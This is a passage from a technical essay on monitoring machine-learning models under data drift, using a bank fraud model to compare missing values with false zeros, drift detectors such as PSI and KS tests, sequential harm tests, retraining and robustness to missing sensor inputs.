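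Assuming that P(Y|X) has stayed the same, known as covariate shift, does not remove the need for a small λ. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, even under this assumption, learning without new labels isn't guaranteed to succeed unless the old and new inputs are similar and some model in the family does well on both. They also found that a common remedy, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new data, can greatly improve the model in one task and badly damage it in another, even when the available data look identical.

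The other terms can also make the bound useless. For a model that weighs three features and applies a cutoff, V is 4. With 100,000 rows from each period and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone adds about 13 percentage points to the bound. With a V of one million, which is modest for a neural network, and a million rows, the bound on the error exceeds 2,000%.

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, checked 25 published bounds of this kind. Twenty-two contained a term that nobody can estimate without new labels, and none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound. Breitholtz and Johansson then tested four bounds on images of digits and X-rays, under favourable conditions in which P(Y|X) was constant. All four initially allowed an error above 100%. Using part of the training data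 to tighten the calculation made some of them informative. Even those assume covariate shift, which no statistical test can verify without labels. The bounds are more useful for identifying an operator's assumptions than for monitoring a model.

### A missing value and a false zero

When an input disappears, the model loses information. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, prove a general result about this:

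lowest possible error using V₁ ≥ lowest possible error using V₁ and V₂

Anyone who has both inputs can ignore one, so having more can't hurt. The two sides are equal if, for example, V₂ only repeats what V₁ already shows.

The same proof covers unreliable sources, because a garbled copy of an input cannot be more useful than the original. If a vendor's risk scores for small shops have always been poor, a model trained on them learns to give them little weight. The model's error is steady, but higher than it would be with good scores.

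A false zero does more harm than a missing value. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 payments of $400 at shops with a merchant score of 0.5, with 800 made at home and 200 made 1,200 km away. The simple fraud model from the card example scores the home payments 0.04 and the distant ones 0.60. We assume that these scores are the true probabilities of fraud, that a missed fraud costs $400, that wrongly blocking a customer costs $80, and that an analyst's review costs $40 and is always correct. Under these assumptions, the bank's cutoffs of 0.1 and 0.5 give the lowest expected cost.

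If the location feed fails and the pipeline marks the distance as missing, the sensible score is the average over the distances the payment might have had, which is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.60, or about 0.15. At that score, every payment goes to an analyst. If the pipeline fills in zero instead, every payment scores 0.04 and goes through.

| Distance the model receives | What the bank does | Cost per 1,000 payments |
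|---|---|---|
| Correct | Approves 800, blocks 200 | About $19,000 |
| Marked as missing | Reviews all 1,000 | $40,000 |
| Zero, taken as real | Approves all 1,000 | About $60,000 |

With these features and costs, the bank can't avoid the first $21,000 of extra cost while the feed is down, because the information is gone. The other $20,000 or so comes from treating the zero as a real value.

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, explain the difference in terms of P(Y|X). If the data include a marker for missing values, the chance of fraud given "missing" is 15% whether the feed fails for 1% of payments or for all of them. The outage changes only the mix of inputs, so a model trained with the marker stays correct. This holds if values go missing at random, or for reasons that depend only on features that always arrive. Without the marker, a recorded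 zero can also mean that the distance is missing, so the outage changes P(Y|X), which is concept drift. Before the fault, 4% of payments with a recorded distance of zero were fraudulent, and now 15% are.

Their real example comes from hospital records. Of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 at a regional healthcare provider, only 40.5% had a vaccination on file, although the true rate in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3% according to public health data. Many people had been vaccinated at a pharmacy or a stadium, and no one had informed the provider. If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly without any change in the patients.

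False zeros can raise a model's error without limit when the error measure has no upper bound. Zhou and colleagues show this with two features that offset each other. Suppose the outcome is 10X₁ + X₂ plus noise, and X₂ is −10X₁ plus noise, where X₁ and both noise terms have a variance of 1. A model that receives both features has a mean squared error of 1. If X₁ starts arriving as zero, the model's predictions depend on X₂ alone and its error rises to 101, while always guessing the average outcome would give an error of 2. Larger weights can widen this gap without limit. For linear models, they derive a correction from the share of nonzero values before and after the change, but it assumes that values go missing completely at random and that nothing else has changed.

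A marker for a missing value can also help a model predict. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of an emergency patient who can't say whether they take blood thinners. A brain injury may be the reason, so the missing answer is a sign of injury. A model can use such signs if engineers train a separate version for each combination of available features. With enough data, this gives the best possible predictions whatever the reason for the gaps, but 14 features would require 16,384 versions.

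The drawback is that values have to keep going missing for the same reasons. Suppose a bank's model has learned to treat a missing location as suspicious because thieves switch off their phones' location service. If the location feed breaks for everyone, the model will flag honest customers too.

### Why inputs alone do not reveal accuracy

A bank that waits months for labels would like to estimate its model's accuracy from the inputs it already has. Deng's two imaginary worlds showed that unlabelled records don't limit how large the error can be. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, nobody can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy without assumptions that determine the new P(Y|X). Estimating accuracy is then as hard as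 finding the best possible model for the new data.

An example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose a bank's rule flags every distant payment as fraud. In the old data, 260 of every 1,000 payments were distant. Now 380 are, and the bank doesn't know why.

| What happened | Frauds | Distant frauds | Distant honest payments | Errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data | 100 | 80 | 180 | 200 |
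| Fraud rose, but thieves and customers behave as before | 300 | 240 | 140 | 200 |
| The share of fraud at each distance stayed the same | 134 | 117 | 263 | 280 |
| Honest customers travel more | 100 | 80 | 300 | 320 |

The inputs are the same in the last three rows, but the error is 20%, 28% or 32% depending on the explanation, so the inputs alone don't determine the error. Garg and colleagues make the same point with the first two explanations, known as label shift and covariate shift, where a method that estimates the error correctly under one must get it wrong under the other.

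They nevertheless offer a practical method, called average thresholded confidence. It sets a confidence threshold on old labelled data so that the share of predictions below the threshold equals the model's error rate. The share of predictions below that threshold on new data is then the estimated error. In their tests, mostly on images, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The tests included blurred or noisy pictures and unfamiliar subgroups, changes that often lower a model's confidence along with its accuracy.

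A false zero has the opposite effect. Before the location feed fails, the fraud model is 60% confident about the 200 distant payments in the earlier example and 96% confident about the 800 at home, so the threshold would lie between 60% and 96%. After the failure, the model is 96% confident that each of the 1,000 payments is honest. None falls below the threshold, so the method estimates an error of zero, even though about 151 are fraudulent.

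Checking whether several models agree doesn't solve this either, since they may all receive the same zero. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement can rise while predictions are consistently wrong. Its method adds a large general-purpose model's predictions as a check, and this generally outperformed the alternatives in its experiments. Such a check is more useful if the added model uses different inputs.

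### One shift with two possible causes

In the music service that Leest and colleagues studied, a real drop in listening and a failed database join look alike in the records. The two estimation methods they compared, importance weighting and optimal transport, each assume one of these causes.

Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled rows that resemble the new ones, then recalculates the model's performance. It assumes that people with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before. After a failed join, it gives extra weight to old subscribers with zero activity, who really had stopped listening, so it overestimates how many people will leave. Optimal transport pairs each new row with an old one and copies the old label across, assuming that the records have changed but the outcomes haven't. That assumption suits a failed join but fails when people really do listen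 less.

The table gives the average error of each method's estimate of the F1 score, over 30 simulated draws.

| Simulated change | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join fails for half of the rows | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Choosing the wrong method is worse than not estimating at all, and the recorded inputs don't show which one is right.

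Leest and colleagues propose getting the missing information from the pipeline instead. Engineers record whether each join succeeded, how old each stored table is, how far a stream of events has fallen behind, and which version of the code produced each feature. If the join now fails for 30% of rows, they also make it fail for 30% of the old labelled rows. They then reweight those rows to match the current population, using only features the fault hasn't affected, and score the model against the old labels.

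The tests used twelve benchmark datasets and data about music subscribers, taxi trips and loans. With simulated missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 score for the music service was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.157 for optimal transport. The combined method was usually the best, but on the loan data, assuming an unchanged F1 score did slightly better, with an error of 0.029 against 0.034. When four faults happened at once, estimates improved with each fault the engineers had identified, so even an incomplete record of the faults helped.

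The same procedure can estimate which repairs are worth making. In a twelve-week simulation of the music service, a join to the user profile table failed for many subscribers in week 6, but fixing it would have gained little. A wrong mapping of payment methods mattered much more. In week 12, refreshing an outdated activity table would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more of the subscribers who left.

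These results come from favourable conditions. Leest and colleagues inserted the faults themselves, and they tested cases where some faults go unnoticed but not cases where engineers identify the wrong one. The method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the recorded data did not capture.

Instrumentation also covers only the operator's own systems. A bank can record whether its join to the vendor's file succeeded and how old the file is, but not how the vendor produced the scores, unless the vendor agrees to share that.

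## Experiments on detecting data drift

Labels for a fraud model can take months to arrive, so engineers monitor its inputs in the meantime. A drift detector compares current inputs with a reference set, such as the training data, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. Inputs alone can't prove that a model has become less accurate, but an alarm is useful if it usually comes with a loss of accuracy and rarely goes off without one, both of which experiments can measure.

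### How the detectors work

The simplest checks need no statistics. A schema describes the data an engineer expects, including each column's name, type and range of values. A bank's schema might require a distance between 0 and 20,000 km and a merchant score between 0 and 1. A program checks each row against the schema as it arrives, so it catches a renamed column or a negative distance at once. It misses errors that leave the values plausible, such as a location feed that returns zero or switches from kilometres to miles. A rule about the whole batch can catch the zeros. If 80% of payments normally have a distance of zero, the bank could set an alarm for days when more than 90% do.

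The population stability index (PSI), which banks use widely, divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share of rows in each. If pᵢ is the old share in bin i and qᵢ is the new share, then

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The population stability index (PSI) multiplies the change in each bin's share by the natural log of the new share divided by the old, then sums the results. Both factors have the same sign, so any change in a bin adds to the total. Suppose half of a bank's payments used to be under $50 and half over, and the split is now 70/30. The first bin adds 0.2 × 0.336 = 0.067 and the second adds −0.2 × −0.511 = 0.102, so the PSI is about 0.17. Many engineers set the alarm at 0.2, so this change would not trigger it. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual thresholds, under which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial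 change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every value z, it compares the share of old rows at or below z with the share of new rows at or below z, and takes the largest gap:

D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 80% of old payments but only 60% of new ones were under $100, D is at least 0.2. The test then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that two samples from the same distribution would show a gap at least as large as D by chance. A common rule is to raise an alarm when the p-value is below 5%. With a large reference set, that happens when D exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of new rows. This limit is 0.19 for 50 payments and 0.10 for 200, so it adjusts to the batch size, unlike a PSI limit of 0.2.

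PSI and the KS test look at one feature at a time. They would miss a change in which large payments start to come from far away and small ones from nearby, if amounts and distances each keep their old distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical rows and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity of two old rows + average similarity of two new rows − 2 × average similarity of an old row and a new row

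If nothing has changed, the average similarity between rows is about the same within each set as across the two sets, and the result is close to zero. If the average is 0.6 within each set but only 0.4 across them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. To test whether chance could explain this result, a program shuffles the rows between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time.

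The last method trains a classifier to tell old rows from new ones. An engineer labels the rows "old" or "new", trains the classifier on half of them, and tests it on the other half. If the data haven't changed and there are as many old rows as new ones, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 100 test rows, it would get 59 or more right by luck only about 4% of the time, so a score of 59 is evidence of drift. The engineer can also look at the rows the classifier most confidently labels as new to see what the new data look like.

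### False alarms when nothing has changed

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested how often drift detectors raise alarms when there is no drift. He used a dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features, such as age and occupation, and simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing a random batch from the same data each day. In a second test, he gradually raised everyone's age by 5 to 20 years. He ran each test five times, and the table gives the averages. The drift results are for batches of 200. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) is another method that compares whole rows.

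| Detector | False-alarm days out of 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Drift days caught, ages up 5 years | Ages up 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alarm at 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Old-or-new classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

With batches of 50, PSI raised an alarm every single day. The main reason is sampling noise. Fifty random people never match the full dataset exactly, and PSI counts every mismatch as change. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the distribution of PSI when nothing has changed. With B bins, n new rows and m reference rows, it is approximately a chi-square variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/n + 1/m). When the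 reference set is large, the average is therefore

average PSI without drift ≈ (B − 1) / n

Singh used 10 bins, so noise alone gives each feature an average PSI of 9/50 = 0.18, just below the alarm threshold of 0.2. By this formula, each feature has about a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold on a given day. If the features are independent and one exceeding the threshold is enough to raise the alarm, the chance of a false alarm is over 99% a day.

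For batches of 200, the average falls to 0.045 and false alarms should almost vanish, but Singh still counted them on 1.6 days. The gap is wider for batches of 100, where the formula predicts about 7 days and he counted 29. Nearly empty bins may explain the difference. Karasan and Hekimoğlu warn that the approximation breaks down when a bin has fewer than about five expected rows, and that PSI is undefined when a bin is empty.

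A better rule would adjust the alarm threshold to the batch size. For 10 bins and a 5% false-alarm rate per feature, the formula gives a threshold of about 17/n, where n is the number of rows in the batch. That is 0.34 for 50 rows, 0.085 for 200 and 0.0017 for 10,000. A fixed threshold of 0.2 is too low for small batches and far too high for large ones. It would miss the 70/30 split above, which has a PSI of only 0.17 but would almost never occur by chance in a batch of 200.

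Adjusting for batch size does not solve the problem of running many tests. If a bank tests 14 independent features each day at the 5% level, the daily chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. That amounts to about 15 days a month with a false alarm. The chance is lower if the features tend to move together. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Testing each feature at the resulting 0.36% level brings the daily chance back to about 5% but makes real drift harder to detect. Even then, the bank has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

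Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for KS, LSDD and MMD. His tables don't support this, because the corrected and uncorrected rows are identical for all three tests at every batch size. He also gives the corrected limit as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The KS counts are oddly low too, since even a single test at 5% should raise a false alarm on an average of 1.5 days out of 30, and he reports 0.2 to 0.4. The software may have corrected for multiple tests in both runs, but Singh doesn't say how the results for the 14 features were combined.

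The study also uses only one dataset, with drift in one feature. This may understate MMD's performance, since a change in age can get lost among 13 other features. The listed preparation steps don't include rescaling the features, and without rescaling, the features with the largest numbers dominate the similarity score. Random batches from one dataset also lack the variation that weekends, paydays and holidays cause in real data, so the better detectors would probably raise more unnecessary alarms in a bank than they did here. The finding about PSI and small batches is the most reliable, because the theory predicts it.

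### Harmless shifts and missed losses

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an early comparison of drift detectors on two standard image datasets, altered by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class. The best method ran the images through the existing model and applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) tests to its outputs. It detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. A classifier trained to distinguish old data from new needed more images, detecting 21% of the shifts from 100 and 67% from 10,000.

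Some of the shifts they detected did no harm. In one test, the model learned from photographs of objects taken from one side and then received photographs taken from the other. The detectors correctly reported a change, but the model stayed just as accurate. The researchers also found drift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently. To find out whether a shift is harmful, they suggested labelling the rows that look most unlike the old data and checking the model on those. In their tests, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling everything.

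Later experiments also found many harmless shifts. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) created 7,273 shifts, including repeats, in four datasets by leaving some kinds of rows out of the training data and bringing them back later. Using the true labels, they detected a rise in the average error in 1,218 shifts (17%) and in the frequency of large errors in 2,971 (41%). They chose the shifts to expose weak spots in the models, so these percentages are poor evidence of how often drift is harmful in practice.

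Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on records from each later half-year. Its performance barely fell, but several standard detectors raised alarms. The researchers' own method, D3M, raised few. It creates many slightly different versions of the deployed model, all consistent with the training data, and raises an alarm when one of them disagrees with the original unusually often. When the researchers trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on older patients, performance fell clearly and all the methods, including D3M, raised alarms.

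D3M also did well on a set of newly collected images on which models are known to do worse. Given 50 images, it detected the problem in 74% of trials, compared with 12% for a version of the method that won Rabanser's comparison. It was less reliable on a small heart disease dataset, where it detected the problem in 25% of trials when given 20 patients, and results varied widely between runs. Like other methods that compare models, it may miss a false zero.

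Detectors can also fail to raise an alarm when a model gets worse. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added a little random noise to the ages in a dataset of US criminal defendants. A detector that looked at one feature at a time raised no alarm, but the model wrongly flagged more people. They recommend using several kinds of monitoring together, which makes a drop in performance less likely to go unnoticed but increases the chance of false alarms.

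A change in the inputs alone can seriously harm a model's performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that every fraud model tested got steadily worse over four successive periods, although it found no significant change in P(Y|X). The paper attributes the decline to a change in the mix of inputs rather than in the fraud itself. That is plausible, but the test may have missed a small change in P(Y|X).

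### Tests that alarm only on harm

If most shifts are harmless, it makes more sense to test for rising error than for changed inputs. The test also has to allow for repeated checks, since a bank that looks every day has many chances to be fooled. A sequential test limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. The usual rule is to raise an alarm when

lower bound on the average error since deployment > upper bound on the original error + tolerance

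Suppose a bank's tests show that its model's original error was at most 7%, and the bank will tolerate an increase of 2 percentage points. The bank raises an alarm once it is confident that the model's average error since deployment has exceeded 9%.

The average makes the test slow to react when a model has a long good record. Suppose the error is 6.5% for 300 days and then jumps to 12.5%. If the bank wants an alarm when the average passes 8.5%, it has to wait 150 days after the jump, even with perfect labels. It could restart the average every month, but each restart gives the test another chance to raise a false alarm.

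Amoukou and colleagues use this rule without labels. They train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, and track how many new rows it flags. The second model doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it ranks risky rows above safe ones. On US census data, they trained income models for each state on 2014 data and applied them to other states and later years. The test caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only about 2% of its alarms were false. Its guarantee depends on the second model not wrongly flagging more rows after a shift than before. If a broken location feed sends zeros, both models may score risky payments as safe, so the second flags too few rows.

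A few labels make the test more dependable. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model guess the labels for most rows and use a small set of true labels to correct its mistakes:

estimated error = error according to the guessed labels + (true error − error according to the guessed labels, both on the checked rows)

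For example, if the error calculated from guessed labels is 10% on the unchecked rows and 9% on the checked rows, but the true error on the checked rows is 14%, the correction adds the 5-point difference and raises the estimate from 10% to 15%. The correction works on average however bad the guesses are, though bad guesses make the estimate noisier.

In a test with increasingly noisy images, each step supplied 1 labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. The average error crossed the limit at step 600. A method that combined labelled and unlabelled images raised an alarm around step 760, and one that used only the labelled images did so around step 800. A method that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. In a second test, a language model received harder questions from step 200 onward. Its average error crossed the limit at step 280, and the combined method raised an alarm around step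 500, about 30 steps before the method that used only labels.

The guessed labels saved some time, but most of the benefit came from having true labels. To get true labels sooner, a bank that waits months for fraud reports would have to pay investigators to check a few random payments.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use a different kind of sequential test, based on betting. Each new prediction gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of earlier errors that were at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that they will be low. One of the bets multiplies the gambler's money by

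1 − (p − 0.5)

Suppose a gambler starts with $1. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the data distribution has not changed, the gambler gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1 in 100. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would turn the $1 into $111 and set off an alarm with a threshold of $100.

The basic betting test can also react to harmless changes, including ones that make the model's errors smaller. WATCH avoids this by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. When the researchers introduced a harmless change in the mix of people in medical spending data, the basic test raised an alarm but WATCH didn't. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH raised an alarm after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for an earlier sequential test that tracks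 errors directly. The basic test was just as fast as WATCH, so the weighting reduces unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection.

WATCH runs a second test on the inputs alone. If only the main test raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift. But neither test distinguishes a change in people's behaviour from a failed database join. The main test also requires the true outcome soon after each prediction.

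### What retraining achieves

How much retraining on newer data seems to help depends on whether researchers keep the data in time order. If they shuffle the rows before splitting them into training and test sets, the model trains on some rows that are later than the ones it is tested on. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) discusses TabReD, a benchmark that keeps the order. Models that predict by looking up similar past rows are among the best on shuffled data, but do markedly worse when they must predict later rows from earlier ones. Simpler neural networks decline less.

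Retraining usually recovers part of the accuracy lost to drift. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a supply-chain demand forecasting system that retrains after an alarm. Mild drift raised its forecast error from 0.048 to 0.126, and retraining brought it down to 0.069. Severe drift raised the error to 0.217, and retraining reduced it to 0.098. Retraining reversed about 70% of the increase in both cases. False alarms caused about one unnecessary retraining a month, which the researchers considered acceptable.

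It is unclear whether drift alarms are a good way to time retraining. *When to Retrain* (2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining after an alarm, using models that don't learn between retrainings. On artificial data with one sudden change, accuracy afterwards was 70% with the schedule and 61% with the detector. With gradual change, the figures were 71% and 55%. The detector did slightly better when old patterns kept returning, but the difference was not statistically significant.

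Results on real forecasting tasks are mixed. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), which forecasts the load on computer systems, a detector triggered retraining about half as often as a monthly schedule. The forecasts were better for half of the data series, but much worse for one machine. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) found that retraining after alarms improved forecasts of heating demand in every year from 2021 to 2024. More alarms or larger drift did not consistently bring a larger benefit. Two large general-purpose forecasting models, which were not retrained, still did better on average.

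Some experimental results seem to conflict on whether false alarms are harmful. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (Komorniczak, 2026) cites earlier work in which rebuilding a model at fixed intervals gave better accuracy than every drift detector tested. An oversensitive detector can therefore look good if researchers judge it by the model's accuracy. But in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026), more false alarms went with significantly higher error in 26 of 36 combinations of data source, model and detector, and with lower error in only two. The experiments covered four standard data sources, three kinds of model and three detectors, with 500 short streams generated from each source and one sudden change per stream.

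The difference may come from what the models do between alarms. If a model stays fixed until someone rebuilds it, as in Komorniczak's own experiments, even a false alarm gives it fresh data. Vaquet and Hinder's models learn from every new row, and an alarm resets them. Resetting helped when the change was severe, because most of what the model had learned was now wrong, but when the change was mild, models that reset after a correct alarm did worse than those that kept learning. A false alarm does less harm to a bank that retrains on a mix of old and new payments than to one that discards the old payments.

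Even a well-timed update can fail. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tested three models, and for one of them, a policy for choosing when to retrain did worse than never retraining.

### Retraining on faulty data

Retraining can make a model worse if the new data are of lower quality than the old. Vaquet and Hinder describe earlier work by Hinder and colleagues on changes that make labels less reliable without changing the best way to separate the classes. If a bank's staff start to mislabel some honest payments as fraud at random, for example, the model's measured error rises and a detector correctly reports a change. But what the model has learned is still right, and retraining would replace good examples with noisier ones.

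Missing inputs can do more lasting damage. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments, the bank's mistakes and reviews cost about $19,000 with correct distances and about $60,000 when the location feed returned zero. If a drift detector detects the zeros and the bank automatically retrains on payments from the outage once they are labelled, the new model learns to ignore distance. Every payment then gets the average fraud score of about 15% and goes to an analyst, at a total cost of $40,000.

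While the feed is down, retraining saves the bank about $20,000 per 1,000 payments, so it looks like a success. Once an engineer repairs the feed, the old model would cost $19,000 again, but the new one still doesn't use distance and costs $40,000 until the bank retrains it again. If the bank had checked the feed before retraining and kept a copy of the old model, it could have restored that model on the day of the repair.

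## Experiments on missing inputs

A bank can prepare its fraud model for missing inputs before an outage instead of retraining it during one. To compare ways of doing this, researchers train a model on complete data, remove or corrupt some of its inputs during testing, and measure how much worse it performs. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) describes a common version, in which the same type of input is missing from every test case while the others remain available.

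Such tests are easy to repeat. The researchers also know exactly which inputs are missing because they removed them, whereas the operator of a deployed system often has to find out.

### Filling the gap

Zero is the easiest replacement for a missing value, but the fraud model showed that it can be a bad one. The average of past values can be a bad replacement too. In the earlier example of 1,000 payments of $400, 800 came from customers at home and 200 from customers 1,200 km away, so the average distance is 240 km. At that distance the fraud score is 0.08, and the bank approves every payment, just as it does with zeros. The correct score for a payment with an unknown distance is 0.15, which would send it to an analyst. The average distance gives too low a score because the fraud score rises slowly with distance at first and then steeply.

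Filling in the average can still work if engineers also do it during training. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites a result by Josse and colleagues that a flexible enough model will then approach the best possible predictions as the amount of training data grows. Such a model can learn that a distance of exactly 240 km almost always means the feed was down. The simple fraud formula can't learn this, because it has a single weight for all distances.

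When an input is a stream of readings, a program can also repeat the last reading until new data arrive. Engineers call this forward-filling, and it works well for a quantity that changes slowly, such as the temperature of a large tank.

A more direct solution is to tell the model that the value is missing. *Handling and Interpreting Missing Modalities in Patient Clinical Trajectories* (2026) does this for medical records with a learned code for each type of data:

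h = M × Encoder(x) + (1 − M) × t

M is 1 if the data x are present and 0 if they are missing. The encoder converts x into numbers the model can use. When M is 0, the code t replaces those numbers. Training adjusts t along with the model's other parameters.

To prepare the model for missing inputs, the training program also removes each type of data 15% of the time. This method, called dropout training, needs no new equipment. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026), its benefit varies substantially between models and datasets.

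Zhou and colleagues' theory predicts that markers will do better than unmarked zeros. *From Sensors to Silicon* (Darvishi, 2026) sets out a test of this for a system that diagnoses faults in small connected devices. Some versions receive markers for missing readings and the age of each reading, while others have the gaps filled with zeros or estimates. The test measures how steeply performance falls as readings go missing.

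### Losing four sensors or seven

Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested event detectors on eight-channel sensor data. The data came from Japanese earthquake sensors, an optical fibre in a Utah borehole, and vibrating industrial machines. Dropout training zeroed each channel with 20% probability in each example but always kept at least one. Kurosawa then zeroed random sets of channels in the test data.

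The results are AUC scores, where AUC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random example with an event than to a random one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. CEPHALON is Kurosawa's own detector and is more complicated than the other three, which are standard designs.

| Detector | No channels lost | Four lost | Seven lost |
|---|---|---|---|
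| CEPHALON without dropout training | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 |
| CEPHALON with dropout training | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 |
| Simple convolutional network with dropout training | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 |
| Temporal convolutional network with dropout training | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 |
| Small transformer with dropout training | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 |

Dropout training almost eliminated the damage from losing four channels, but both versions of CEPHALON performed close to chance when seven were missing. One likely reason is that dropout training rarely removes that many channels. In each pass through the roughly 20,000 training examples, a 20% dropout rate removes exactly four channels from about 900 examples (4.6%) and seven from only one or two.

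That can't be the whole explanation, since the two convolutional networks had the same training and still scored about 0.75. Kurosawa warns against concluding much from this condition, because a single channel gives any detector very little information.

CEPHALON also has redundant components inside the model, with eight parallel branches and three output units. When the sensors were working, losing all but one branch or all but one output unit barely changed its score. But this redundancy can't replace missing readings, and simpler detectors without it handled the loss of seven channels at least as well.

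The models ranked differently on noisy inputs than on missing ones. When Kurosawa added noise about three times as powerful as the signal, CEPHALON scored 0.899 with dropout training and 0.603 without it. The two convolutional networks, which had performed best with missing channels, fell to 0.51 and 0.50. A model's performance with missing sensors is therefore a poor guide to its performance with noisy ones.

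The task is also very easy when all the sensors work, as Kurosawa acknowledges, and the channels probably repeat much of the same information.

### Missing readings and wrong readings

A faulty sensor often keeps sending plausible but wrong numbers. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for testing how such faults affect models that estimate something hard to measure from other sensors, such as a tyre's temperature from driving data. The benchmark covers nine datasets. It simulates ten kinds of fault, including constant offsets, slow drift, noise and readings stuck at one value. Each test corrupts one sensor, at 20 levels of severity.

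Averaged over all these faults, an ordinary transformer's error was 1.72 times its error with working sensors. For XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, the ratio was 1.28 without any special training. Stuck readings did the most harm on average. Each model did worse in at least one test than predicting the training average would have.

Brandt and colleagues also applied dropout training to the transformer. The next table, calculated from their averages, shows the error as a multiple of the ordinary transformer's error with working sensors.

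| Condition | Ordinary transformer | With dropout training |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors sound | 1.00 | 1.27 |
| One faulty sensor that nobody has detected | 1.72 | 1.88 |
| One faulty sensor, detected and replaced by its average | Not reported here | 1.31 |

Dropout training reduced the relative increase in the transformer's error when sensors developed faults, but made its error without faults higher. With undetected faults, its error was about 10% higher than the ordinary version's. It did well only when the fault was detected and the sensor's readings were replaced with their average, the kind of gap it had been trained on.

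Kurosawa found no such loss of accuracy when all sensors worked, perhaps because the task was easy and the score was too close to perfect to show one. In Brandt and colleagues' heart-rate data, the typical error with working sensors rose from about 7 beats per minute to 12. An operator whose sensors seldom fail would face that larger error every day. It might be better to use the ordinary model normally and switch to the one designed for missing inputs when a detector finds a fault.

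The effect of a fault also depended heavily on the dataset. In a simulated chemical plant with 33 measured variables, most models lost about 1% or less of their accuracy. In a battery dataset, which has only current, voltage and temperature signals, the average error at least doubled for every model. The difference is probably partly because the plant has more sensors that can make up for a faulty one.

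### Losing the most recent readings

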